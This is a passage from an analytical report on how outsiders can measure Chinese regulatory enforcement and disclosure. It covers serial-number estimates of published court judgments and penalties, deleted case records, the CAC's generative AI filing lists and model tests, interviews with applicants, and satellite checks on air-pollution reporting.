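The second assumption can fail because of timing. If an office issues 250 decisions in a year and publishes 40, all from the first six months, the highest public number will be close to 125. The researcher will then estimate a total of about 125 and a disclosure rate of 32%, twice the true rate. Slow publication has the same effect, because the latest decisions, which have the highest numbers, are not yet public.

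Taking decisions down after a set period causes the opposite error, making an office seem to publish less than it does. The Chaoyangmen notice was due to stay public for only three months, until 9 June 2025. If an office published all 40 of its decisions at an even pace over a year but took each one down after three months, a researcher looking in late December would find only numbers 31 to 40. The researcher would estimate a total of 43, which is nearly right, but would conclude that the office had published less than a quarter of its decisions.

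Choosing which cases to publish by subject need not distort the estimated total. Suppose a regulator publishes every fine for missing AI labels and hides every case that touches on national security. If both kinds of case come up evenly through the year, the published document numbers are still spread evenly and the estimated total is still sound. But the researcher can't assume that the hidden cases resemble the public ones. Estimating the total only requires that a document's chance of being public doesn't depend on its number. Describing the missing records requires that it doesn't depend on their content either, and a regulator that hides cases for a reason almost certainly violates that condition.

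When some records are missing, *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating lower and upper limits. The lower limit is the share if none of the missing records belong to the category of interest, and the upper limit is the share if all of them do. If an office issued 250 decisions and 10 of the 100 it published concern AI, then AI's share of all 250 is between 4% and 64%. This range is accurate but too wide to be of much use, and it narrows only if the office publishes more of its decisions.

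### Court judgments and State Council documents

Chinese courts are the best test of the method so far. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts nationwide to upload their judgments to one website, China Judgments Online, which held more than 166 million by July 2026. Courts number their cases in order, but until recently outsiders could not tell how many cases a given court had heard.

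Wu, Roberts and four colleagues published a solution in *Addressing Missingness in Serialized Bureaucratic Data* (2025), and Wu and Yang explain it in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. The team used more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts, published between 2013 and 2022. Case numbers restart each year in every subdivision of a court, such as the one for criminal trials, so the team applied the formula to each subdivision separately. The China Data Lab's project page, also called *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, gives an example with seven public cases numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11, for which the formula estimates a total of about 12.

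The team then needed true totals to check the estimates against, but China does not systematically publish these for individual courts. They searched the annual work reports of 300 randomly chosen courts and added internal statistics from Henan, a province in central China, which gave them 110 comparisons. The estimates' median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases.

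These results are good, but half of the errors were larger than the median, and courts that report their caseloads may also number their cases in a more orderly way than courts that don't. Still, errors of this size hardly affect the main findings. If the estimated total of civil cases were 9.5% too high, an estimated disclosure rate of 40% would really be about 44%.

Disclosure rates differ much more by type of case. Between 2013 and 2018 courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases, which are mostly disputes between citizens and the state, and 40% of civil cases. Privacy explains part of the difference, because many civil cases concern families or end in mediation. Wu and Yang suspect that political sensitivity also plays a role, especially in administrative cases. Coastal provinces tended to publish more than western ones, with Xinjiang and Tibet often far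 behind. The team found that the national disclosure rate fell substantially from 2021, although uploads have partly recovered since 2024.

Research at Leiden University applied the same formula to about 310,000 policy documents from more than 80 government and Party websites. Policy documents are also numbered by issuing body and year. The disclosure rate for *guofa*, the State Council's most authoritative series, reached 88% in 2018 and had fallen to 54.5% by 2022. The rate for the council's General Office documents fell from 88% in 2020 to 75% in 2022. Provincial rates varied widely.

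The Leiden research identified the subjects of unpublished documents by collecting the titles of policies cited in other official documents, such as a local government's list of instructions. Science and technology, security and Party affairs were among the less public topics, while education and the environment were more open. The central government never released its 2021 to 2025 plan for science, technology and innovation, for example, but outsiders know of it because local documents refer to it. AI is part of science and technology, so it belongs to a field where Chinese authorities publish less than usual.

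### Comparing the record with an independent list

Serial numbers show how many records are missing, but identifying them takes a list from another source. Securities rules require China's listed companies to disclose their lawsuits. In *Authoritarian transparency*, Liu, Wong and colleagues (2022) used these disclosures to check which of the judgments the courts had made public. Local courts had withheld more than 60% of the judgments.

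That is close to the estimate, based on serial numbers, that courts left about 60% of civil cases unpublished. The two studies cover different cases, so the match could be partly luck, but it is reassuring that two methods with different weaknesses give results of the same order of magnitude.

Unlike serial numbers, the baseline also showed that courts were more likely to suppress a judgment when the company was state-owned or was the defendant in its home court, especially in the year before the provincial Party secretary was promoted. Companies whose cases became public later suffered economically, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had fallen out of favour with the government. If AI regulators behaved like these courts, a published penalty would partly reflect a company's political standing. That could be another reason why so many of the CAC's typical cases involve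 obscure local firms.

An outside list has its own selection bias. Publicly traded companies are larger than most litigants, and some may leave out embarrassing lawsuits. If companies and courts hide the same cases, the comparison will underestimate how many are missing.

He Haibo (何海波), a law professor at Tsinghua University, used press coverage as his baseline. In a talk translated in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023), he reported that courts had published nothing on 38% of the high-profile cases he checked. Of the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court holds up as models, 37% were missing entirely and another 35% were only partly public. He took this as evidence of selective publication. But by his own figures, courts also left about 37% of all their 2017 documents unpublished, so high-profile cases may not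 have gone unpublished much more often than ordinary ones. The gaps in the guiding cases are more informative, since courts have little reason to hide judgments that their own superiors recommend.

Official totals, when researchers can get them, are the simplest baseline. In the Henan study, Liebman and colleagues obtained internal court statistics for 2014. The province's courts completed 685,890 cases that year and put 286,101 documents online, or about 41%. Rates at individual courts ranged from 14% to 83%. When the team presented these findings in Henan in 2017, judges told them the problem was much reduced and perhaps solved, and one expected courts to be disclosing 80% to 90% of their cases. But reports from 55 courts for 2016 showed an average of 54%.

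The comparison works only if both figures count the same thing. Courts sometimes issue several documents in one case, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of cases published. After the team excluded mediated cases, which courts need not publish, one county court had posted more documents than it had remaining cases.

Censorship explains only some of the variation between Henan's courts. Liebman and colleagues found that courts with high disclosure rates also published more divorce cases, which the rules told them to anonymise and later banned them from posting. Some courts therefore looked more transparent than others because they were careless about privacy rules that the others followed. Local lawyers said that cases involving well-connected parties were often missing, but only three of the 2,472 published explanations for withholding a judgment gave the suppression of collective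 cases or the catch-all rule on "inappropriate" ones as the reason. A regulator's gaps could likewise come from secrecy, an overworked clerk or a strict reading of the rules, and the estimated total would be the same in each case.

### Records that disappear after publication

Both methods become harder to use when officials remove documents that were once public. Liebman, Stern and colleagues could measure such removals in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023) because they had kept copies of all 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018. They compared the number of judgments on the official website in August 2020 and July 2021. Criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 had fallen by 633,153, or 9%, and administrative judgments by about 5%, while civil judgments had increased slightly.

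The team then compared their copies with the website crime by crime. For 2015, their database held 23,044 cases of "picking quarrels and causing trouble", a charge that the authorities sometimes use against dissidents, and the website held none. The website also had no extortion cases, compared with 4,152 in the database, and one case of illegal business activities, compared with 4,603.

The researchers sampled and read more than 1,200 of the deleted cases and found mostly routine crime. Many of the illegal business cases concerned the unlicensed sale of goods such as cigarettes. The researchers use the term "sensitivity contagion" for this pattern, in which a few awkward cases lead officials to remove the whole category. Removing a category also biases the public record, and adjusting for the number of missing cases cannot correct that bias. A researcher who studied what remained in 2021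 might conclude that Chinese courts hardly ever tried anyone for extortion.

Foreign observers have a particular interest in trademark counterfeiting cases. Almost half of those from 2015 and 2016 had been deleted, and most of the deleted cases involved well-known international brands. The Hinrich Foundation's *The case of the missing cases* argues that analysts of China's intellectual property protection, who rely on such records, should estimate what is missing instead of discarding the data.

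The total number of judgments can rise even while some are being deleted. Between July 2021 and July 2022, the number of criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018 on the website rose by 2.6%, but the increase came from newly posted appeals and changes to prisoners' sentences. Trial judgments continued to decline slightly, so the rise did not mean that officials were restoring deleted cases. Liebman and colleagues also warn that the website was unstable, that some removals may have corrected errors or duplicates, and that they do not know who ordered the deletions. They doubt that such reasons could explain the almost complete removal of cases involving certain crimes.

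Websites also lose records by accident. The Leiden research retested a sample of more than 4,000 links to policy documents after two years and found that about 80% still worked. Redesigned websites had broken 7.7% of the links, and only 1.9% led to deliberately removed documents.

The loss was most extreme for lawsuits against the state. In October 2023 the website held 556,353 administrative judgments from 2019 and only 854 from 2022. Courts concluded more than 670,000 administrative cases in 2022, according to He Haibo's figures in Pekingnology, so about one in 800 was public, and the drop does not mean that Chinese citizens had almost stopped suing their government.

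Serial numbers could not have corrected this count, because the formula needs at least one number from each court's series. Even if each of the 854 judgments had come from a different court, over three-quarters of the 3,638 courts would have published none. The formula works best where a regulator publishes a fair share of its decisions. Where a regulator publishes next to nothing, the only remedy is an official total or some other outside baseline.

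### What carries over to AI enforcement

There seems to be no published study that applies the serial-number estimate to the CAC's AI penalties or filings, though a thorough search might find one. The approach is plausible, because other Chinese agencies number their penalties much as courts number their cases. The culture commission of Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, penalised an advertising company over a website that offered Japanese cartoons for download, in a decision numbered F-000017 of 2025. An earlier decision from the same office, in a case it opened in June, is F-000010. The numbers rise through the year, but these two are not enough to tell how long the series is, since other decisions may be public. The emergency management bureau of Dongcheng, a district of Beijing, had reached number 38 by the end of September 2025.

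The Dongcheng notice masks the company's name, as many CAC notices do. If each notice included the number of the decision behind it, researchers could remove duplicate cases without knowing the company's name.

Local cyberspace offices probably number their decisions too, but numbered CAC decisions are hard to find publicly. Anyone trying the method would first have to collect full decisions from individual local offices, check that the numbers rise with the dates, and find out whether AI cases are numbered in the same series as cases about data leaks and banned content.

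The market regulator may be a better place to start, because its publication rule requires each published decision to come with a summary that gives the decision's number. Some gaps in the numbers would have a legitimate explanation, since cases that ended only in a warning stay unpublished. The numbers would also cover everything from spoiled food to false advertising, so the limits on the number of AI cases could be as wide as 4% to 64%.

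A more basic obstacle is that a summons to an enforcement interview produces no penalty decision, so it uses no serial number. In 2025 the internet regulators of Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, held 259 enforcement interviews and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. Even a perfect estimate from serial numbers would count the 15 penalties but none of the interviews. A real estimate would also be rough with so few documents. If three of the 15 decisions were public, it would typically be off by about four. Offices in small cities probably impose even fewer penalties on AI companies, and most may have no public decisions.

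Changsha's own totals are more useful than any estimate. If all seven cases that it highlighted ended in penalties, the office publicised just under half of its penalties that year. With annual totals from other cities, outsiders could do the same calculation, provided that the offices count companies, cases and interviews in the same way. If an office reports a total but publishes few cases, outsiders can at least work out how many it left unpublished.

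A guide from Guangzhou's city government explains that a generative AI service receives its published filing number after it passes the filing, so if the numbers run in order, a refused application would leave no gap. The CAC announces the total number of filed services, which was 346 on 31 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Local figures can help check the national total. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports over 200 filed models in the city, 30% of the national total, which implies roughly 670 nationwide in January 2026. The published entries cannot show how many applications were refused or how many services never applied.

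Nobody has a set of AI penalties comparable to the listed companies' lawsuits, but researchers could build one. Listed AI companies may report serious penalties to investors, app stores show when a product vanishes, and journalists learn of orders that officials never announce. A researcher could collect cases from these sources first, then check how many the CAC had published. The cases would include the removal of EchoMe and the instruction to Tencent and Ant over ChatGPT. The resulting disclosure rate would apply only to penalties that outsiders can notice in some other way. It would miss warnings and summonses that leave no trace in an app store, so the true rate for all enforcement would probably be lower.

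Without such an estimate, an observer can't tell a falling disclosure rate from falling enforcement. Suppose a regulator imposes 200 penalties on AI companies in each of two years, while its disclosure rate falls from 88% to 54.5%, as the rate for the State Council's *guofa* documents did. Published penalties would drop from 176 to 109, and an observer who counted them would report that enforcement had weakened by 38%. If the decisions carried usable serial numbers, the observer could see that the total had not changed.

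The correction could still be wrong for AI cases. If officials become more secretive about technology than about other subjects, a disclosure rate estimated from all of an office's penalties will be too high for its AI cases, and the corrected figure will still be too low. Conversely, the CAC had good reason to publicise AI cases more than usual during the labelling campaigns of 2025 and 2026, so applying an office's average rate to those months would overestimate its AI penalties.

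## Registration records and interviews with companies

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first submit it to the CAC, which can keep it off the market without imposing a penalty. The CAC publishes the names of the services it approves, which gives outsiders a second official record besides the penalties. To learn what happened to the other applicants, outsiders have to ask people who have been through the process.

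### How a service gets approved

The fullest public account of the registration procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the procedure. They described two parallel filings. The algorithm filing, which dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, is done online and is largely a formality. The newer filing, which lawyers call the large-model filing, covers generative AI services for the public, and officials test the product before accepting the filing.

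For the newer filing, the company first assesses its own service against security requirements that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024 and that became a national standard in 2025. It must show how the product avoids 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, psychological harm and "violating core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, an extract from a WIRED article. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the process said companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe. Companies also needed 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer,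 about half of them on ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The company then opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials question the model, ask for changes and test it again until they are satisfied. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC gives this work to outside agencies, but nobody could name one. A later Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, describes an exam of 2,000 questions and a requirement to refuse at least 95% of prompts designed to draw out subversive or politically sensitive content. To discourage excessive caution, the 2024 requirements also set a limit of 5% on the share of questions a model could refuse. This limit must apply to a separate set of questions, because no model could meet both requirements on the same set.

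The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval. Once a service passes, the province announces it, usually on the social network WeChat, and the CAC compiles the announcements into national notices. A live product must display the name of its model and the filing number.

### Which services never file

An app that runs on someone else's approved model only has to register with the local office. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) advises foreign companies to consider this route. The firm behind the guide sells help with entering the Chinese market, so it has a reason to make the route sound manageable, but the CAC's own notices describe the same division.

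Neither procedure covers models that a developer uses only inside the company, which is the largest gap for anyone concerned with frontier AI. A lab could use such a model for months before it had to file anything. Officials know that these models exist. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that the authorities met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones.

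It is harder to tell whether the filing rules apply to services for business customers. Bit Wise found that these services face much lower hurdles than public ones, which might encourage developers to sell to companies or to launch abroad while they wait. But industry insiders said that officials interpret "public" broadly and have asked for filings on some products meant only for businesses.

Approval also covers less than the phrase "approved model" suggests. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a Wall Street Journal article (Woo, 2025), reports that American researchers who downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers found that much of the censorship disappeared. Officials had presumably tested the service with its filters in place, and the downloaded model may behave quite differently.

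### What the lists contain

The two filings produce two lists, and confusing them leads to large errors. The algorithm register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) calculated these figures in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* from the Word files that the CAC publishes in batches. The list of generative AI services that had passed the newer filing had 748 entries in December 2025.

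Researchers have used the longer list to describe the industry. Pi and colleagues found that 67% of entries were generative AI services and another 20% were generative tools for business clients. About three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm, while Tencent had 33, ByteDance 23 and the search company Baidu 19. Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records in *China's AI Landscape* and concluded that China's AI industry looks more like a free-for-all than a state-run race.

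Growth rates are less certain. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative entries in April 2025 and put growth at 250 to 300 a month. The percentages from Pi and colleagues imply about 5,080 generative entries seven months later, a rise of only about 190 a month. Growth may have slowed, or the two teams may have treated duplicate entries differently. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which may lead some to register algorithms they otherwise wouldn't.

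The shorter list is better evidence of enforcement because officials test the services it includes. It grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). The table gives later counts.

| Period | New filings | New local registrations | Total filings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (whole year) | 446 | 330 | 748 |
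| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February, and a later entry from the same source covers March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) covers July and August. The last row comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. The figures for May and June were calculated by subtraction.

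New filings jumped in May and June, just after the CAC began its campaign against unfiled services on 30 April, and local registrations rose almost fivefold over the ten months. Companies rushing to comply could explain these increases, as could a surge in new products or faster handling by local offices. The lists don't show which explanation is right, but they give some support to the idea that a campaign can change what companies do as well as what regulators punish.

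Each total adds the new filings to the previous total without subtracting services that have closed, so it counts approvals rather than services in operation. When Graylin visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, far fewer models were on show than the year before, when there were more than 100, while the CAC's total kept climbing.

### What an entry proves

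Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese algorithm register with Britain's, which covers algorithmic tools in central government. The British register had about eighty records by 2025. They are public and searchable, and describe each tool's purpose, data and risks. However, officials don't check them, and departments face no formal penalty for failing to register a tool. One record, for a police tool that predicts domestic abuse, lists 46 risk factors. According to the record, an impact assessment would be done before the tool went into use. By 2025 the record still had no assessment, and outsiders could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

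A Chinese entry contains only the algorithm's name, type, owner, product, purpose and number. The regulator keeps the self-assessment and technical details. An outsider therefore learns far more about a British tool, although nobody has verified the description. Beyond the basic details, a Chinese entry shows only that the regulator accepted the filing. How useful that is as evidence depends on how carefully officials checked, which Pi and colleagues could not observe. They doubt that the authorities have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions in full.

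The dates of entries are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's first entry in the algorithm register appeared in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. The public entry need not identify a version, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined the later model before its release. Developers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, yet the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists a change to only one filed service. Companies update their models much more often than that, so either they do not report most updates or the CAC publishes only changes to details such as a service's name.

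Outsiders can't tell how long Chinese officials took to review a product unless they know when the company applied. Apple's AI features went on sale in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese regulators approved them only in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The gap could suggest strict review, but Apple also needed Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba, and finding them may have taken up much of that time.

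### Products missing from the list

A researcher can also look for products on the market that have no entry. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country and estimated that about 45% had completed the filing, according to Bit Wise. That would leave roughly 168 that had not. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had completed the filing, about 56% of the other 245 had. The remaining 108 could have been waiting to complete it, offered only to business clients, or operating illegally.

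Live products must display a filing or registration number, so anyone can sample the apps in a store and count how many show one. Researchers could use this to estimate violations without relying on the regulator, but a company whose app shows no number may have filed and failed to display it. To check, researchers would have to look up the product in both the national list and the provincial registrations, where it may appear under a different name.

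The CAC's enforcement suggests that many services operate outside the registration system. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products. At that time, fewer than 1,600 services had completed either procedure. Some of the 14,000 products will have been approved but broken other rules, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many services were unfiled.

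### Refusals and delays

The lists show only approvals, not rejected applications, changes that officials demanded, or companies that gave up. Outright refusals may be rare. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to fail, because a company whose model does not pass adjusts it and tries again. The lists therefore mostly leave out the time and work that companies spend revising their models, and some companies may keep revising and trying again for a long time.

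This makes the length of the list almost useless as a measure of strictness. Suppose that applications arrive at a steady rate and every company keeps trying until it passes. Then approvals per month will equal applications per month, however hard the test is. A harder test only lengthens the queue:

**applications waiting = approvals per month × average wait in months**

The CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, or about 66 a month. At that rate, about 133 applications were pending at any moment if the average wait was two months, and about 800 if it was a year. The published list would look the same in both cases. Strict review would shorten the list only if it made companies give up or discouraged them from applying.

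Outsiders would learn more from waiting times, though these depend on the regulator's workload as well as its standards. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. An understaffed office that asks easy questions can be as slow as a demanding one. When an office speeds up, approvals rise for a while as the queue clears, and outsiders could mistake this for industry growth or lower standards.

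The two best-known accounts of the system differ on how strict it is. Angela Huyue Zhang argued from regulators' incentives that enforcement was lenient. She cited lawyers who saw companies only registering their security assessments with local offices rather than obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model, which made the filing work like a licence. Both may have been right about different filings, since the older one is a formality and the newer one involves tests. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, at least as of 2024.

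### Differences between provinces

Companies file through their local office, and the offices do not all work the same way. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that the offices only passed documents to Beijing. Both accounts could be true, but of different provinces.

Beijing's city government presents fast approval as an achievement. Officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Guidance could help companies build safer products or simply help them pass. A city that competes to have the most approved models has some reason to be lenient, although the central CAC's final approval limits how lenient a local office can be.

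The regional counts do not suggest that Beijing's speed drew in applicants. The city had 216 filed services at the end of February, or 27% of the national total, and 325 in late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The October count was 26% of the national total, so Beijing's share fell slightly.

Local figures also need checking against national ones. The Beijing Municipal Government's January figures imply roughly 670 filings nationwide, but the CAC had already counted 748 by the end of December. The city probably compared its own new figure with an older national one.

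To measure rigour directly, outsiders would need to compare how two provinces handled the same product, or see how many rounds of testing each office demanded. This information isn't public, so the evidence for differences in rigour between provinces is mostly anecdotal.

### What applicants and their lawyers report

Interviews are the main source on failed tests. The Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had to take part in the review. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces the most detailed testimony. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation and had to ask its peers what might have gone wrong. "It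 takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, but the process took months.

Euronews (2024), NBC Chicago and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* all repeated the Hangzhou employee's account. A researcher who collected press reports of failed tests would find at least four and might conclude that failure was common, although all of them rely on one person at one company. Researchers can avoid this mistake only by tracing each report to the person who gave it and counting people instead of articles.

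The agencies that coach companies for the test are another source. Staff at these agencies told the Financial Times about the limit on refusals. The agencies' existence also suggests that the test is more than a formality, because few companies would pay for coaching otherwise. But coaching also means that a pass may reflect good preparation more than safe behaviour in ordinary use.

The CAC does not publish its test questions. The closest public equivalent is a set that Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute released in 2024, which *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites alongside the security requirements. A reader's comment on Language Log lists several questions attributed to Fudan, including one asking how to criticise the economic policies of "a certain large Asian country" and another asking for attention-grabbing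 social media topics about US-Taiwan cooperation. The commenter chose them to illustrate political control, so they do not show what share of the set concerns politics. But everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the priority in the official tests as well.

Outsiders can learn from a leaked or published set of questions which topics matter to officials, but not how officials mark the answers or how many wrong answers they tolerate in practice. Once companies have seen the questions, they can also train their models to answer them.

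Interviews could be more systematic. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025) studied China's campaigns against apps that misuse personal data by interviewing people who work on app compliance. The researchers asked each person to describe the steps of a review by an app store or government agency and the difficulties they had met. The interviews took place over WeChat in Mandarin and lasted 50 to 70 minutes. Asking people who have filed an AI service the same questions would show how many rounds of testing they went through, what changes officials wanted and how long each step took.

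Even careful interviews have biases that do not cancel out:

- Companies that gave up may have no compliance staff left to interview, so the interviews probably understate how often review stops a product.
- Lawyers and coaching agencies earn money from companies that find the process difficult, and their clients may have had more trouble than average. Both would make review look stricter.
- Employees have good reason to fear reprisal. The Hangzhou employee asked not to be named, and people speaking over a Chinese messaging service may leave out whatever would embarrass an official.
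- Managers want to seem compliant, so they may describe official requirements as if their company always met them.

Accounts also become outdated quickly. Bit Wise's lawyers said that the procedure kept changing and that one company's experience might not match another's three months later. Their evidence predates the 2025 standard, Beijing's shorter procedure and most of the approvals on the list.

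### What the labs said in Shanghai

The most recent accounts from inside the industry are the reports on the WAIC by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, which the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis published. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded from his conversations at the WAIC that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that the labs paid comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and almost none to losing control of an AI system.

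If Graylin is right, labs will do roughly what the filing rules require and little more, so the rules matter more than they would elsewhere. Filing can then lead to good behaviour on political content while leaving dangerous capabilities largely untested.

But the evidence consists of one visitor's impressions from unnamed people, and he does not say how many. Some had an interest in the answer, and several argued that American limits on chip sales leave labs with fewer resources for safety testing, which is also an argument for lifting the limits. Lab leaders also said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models' weights, the trained parameters that let others run a model, though the press was reporting around the same time that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have known, that officials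 may have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower. The leaders may also have preferred not to discuss it with a foreign visitor.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more optimistic. He described a growing network of safety institutions and singled out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported developer that evaluates advanced models and studies safety as an engineering problem. The accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin mostly describes commercial labs. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before launch, or that its findings automatically influence regulatory approval.

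### Law-firm notes and stock-exchange filings

Law firms publish advice on how officials behave in practice. In the Chambers guide, the Chinese firm Fangda Partners reports that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign software or servers, and that companion apps must undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. This advice is useful because clients will act on it, but it rarely names a case, and firms that sell compliance advice gain little from telling clients that a rule does not matter.

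Law firms also reveal reasons for compliance other than penalties. Han Kun (2026), another Chinese firm, puts the large-model filing first among the items AI start-ups should check before investors examine the company, and warns that any systematic gap could delay a deal. A start-up may therefore file because it needs investment, even if it thinks the CAC would never notice an unfiled product.

Stock-exchange documents could provide stronger evidence, because companies face legal liability for false statements in them. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of China's leading model developers, listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026 (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *CES 2026 举办，MiniMax、智谱港股上市*, a broker's report). Others may list on the mainland. In June the Shanghai exchange issued guidance for large-model companies that want to do so, according to Merits & Tree.

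Researchers could search these companies' prospectuses and annual reports for the date on which each model completed its filing, any product withdrawn during a review, and any order or penalty from the CAC. They could then compare the results with the CAC's published records, as Liu and colleagues compared listed companies' lawsuits with court judgments.

A prospectus that mentions no trouble with regulators would be weak evidence that there had been none. Hong Kong prospectuses normally report breaches of the law that the company and its advisers consider material, and a summons that led to a quick correction would probably not qualify. A filing that took four rounds of testing probably wouldn't either, because the company broke no rule. A general warning that regulators might restrict the business is just as uninformative, because lawyers add such warnings whether or not officials have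 complained. A dated, specific disclosure would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the CAC had never published the case.

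## Checking official reports against independent measurements: air pollution

Prospectuses, interviews and penalty notices all depend on someone in China deciding to disclose something. Air pollution can be checked more directly, because a satellite can measure the sulphur dioxide over a power plant whatever the plant's managers report. For more than a decade, economists have used such readings to test the figures that Chinese cities and companies send to the government. Some have also measured how pollution changes when enforcement does. Probably no other field of Chinese regulation gives outsiders as much evidence on whether the published record is accurate.

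### How the comparison works

Official and independent readings seldom measure the same thing. A monitor in a chimney records the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas that passes it, while a satellite records the amount in the whole column of air below, including any that has drifted from nearby factories. The levels aren't comparable, so researchers compare how the readings change, preferably around a date when a rule or a monitoring method changed.

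| Official reading after the date | Independent reading | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Polluters cut their emissions |
| Falls | Does not change | Someone misreported, or pollution moved to places without monitors |
| Rises | Does not change | Officials had under-reported before the date |

An independent measurement is useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as its error stays the same. A satellite that always reads 20% too low still shows whether pollution fell by half. The comparison fails if something else that affects pollution changed at the same time, so researchers adjust for weather and season. Some also repeat the calculation for a date or a limit with no legal meaning, to see whether the method finds effects that aren't there.

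### Too many blue skies

From 2000 China's major cities published a daily air pollution index, and the government called any day with an index of 100 or below a "blue-sky day". These days mattered to officials' careers. The national assessment of cities' environmental work from 2006 to 2010 gave up to 20 points for air quality. A city earned all 20 if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. The title of "national environmental protection model city" also required 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012). The local governments that wanted the points also measured the air and reported the results.

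In *Effortless Perfection* (2013, final version 2014), Ghanem and Zhang looked for signs of cheating in confidential daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which was responsible for about 74% of the days that missed the target. For PM10, an index of 100 meant 150 micrograms per cubic metre.

A mayor who is short of blue-sky days can clean the air by closing factories for a week, so a cluster of readings just below 150 would not prove cheating. But nobody can control a city's air to the microgram. Wind and traffic change the readings, so a city that aims for 145 should record 149 and 151 about equally often. A sudden drop in the number of days as readings cross the limit is therefore much more suspicious than a cluster below it.

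The test compares how common readings are on each side of the limit:

**break = ln(frequency just above the limit) − ln(frequency just below it)**

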